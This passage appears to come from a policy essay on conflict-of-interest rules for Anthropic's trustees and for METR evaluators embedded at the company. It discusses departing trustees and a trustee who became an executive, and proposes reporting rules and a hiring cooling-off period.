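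The trust can keep this rule because it doesn't need people who have recently trained Claude. Its trustees have come mostly from policy institutes, charities and safety research, where many suitable candidates have never owned Anthropic shares. METR can't recruit only from those fields if it wants people who know how a frontier company works from the inside.

Jason Matheny, an early trustee and the head of the RAND Corporation, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy research. Paul Christiano, another early trustee, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had no shares to sell, so his move was simpler than the researcher's would be, although the one-year rule on former employers also covers organisations a person has served as a trustee.

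In August 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, went from trustee to Anthropic executive. A trustee who may soon work for the company has an interest in its future even if he owns none of it. The trustees help choose the directors who supervise the executives, and the executives can offer a trustee a job that may be worth a great deal. The 14 million options that Krishna Rao received when he became chief financial officer in 2024 would have shown a paper gain of more than $1.1 billion at the listing price.

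Cuéllar's move exposes a weakness in a test based only on what a person owns now. It doesn't show that the prospect of a job influenced anything he did as a trustee, and Anthropic had good reasons to want someone with his experience. A rule like the one in § 208 on job negotiations would require a trustee to report the first serious conversation about a job and take no further part in decisions about the board, but it wouldn't cover a trustee who only hoped for an offer.

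The same problem could arise with METR's team at Anthropic. Its six members work in the company's offices, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's managers will learn which members are good at the work, and could offer those people jobs with large share grants. METR can require its staff to report such offers and leave the assessment while they consider them. It would struggle to stop them from accepting, because most agreements that bar people from joining another employer are unenforceable under California law. Anthropic could instead adopt a policy of not hiring anyone who had assessed it in the previous year.
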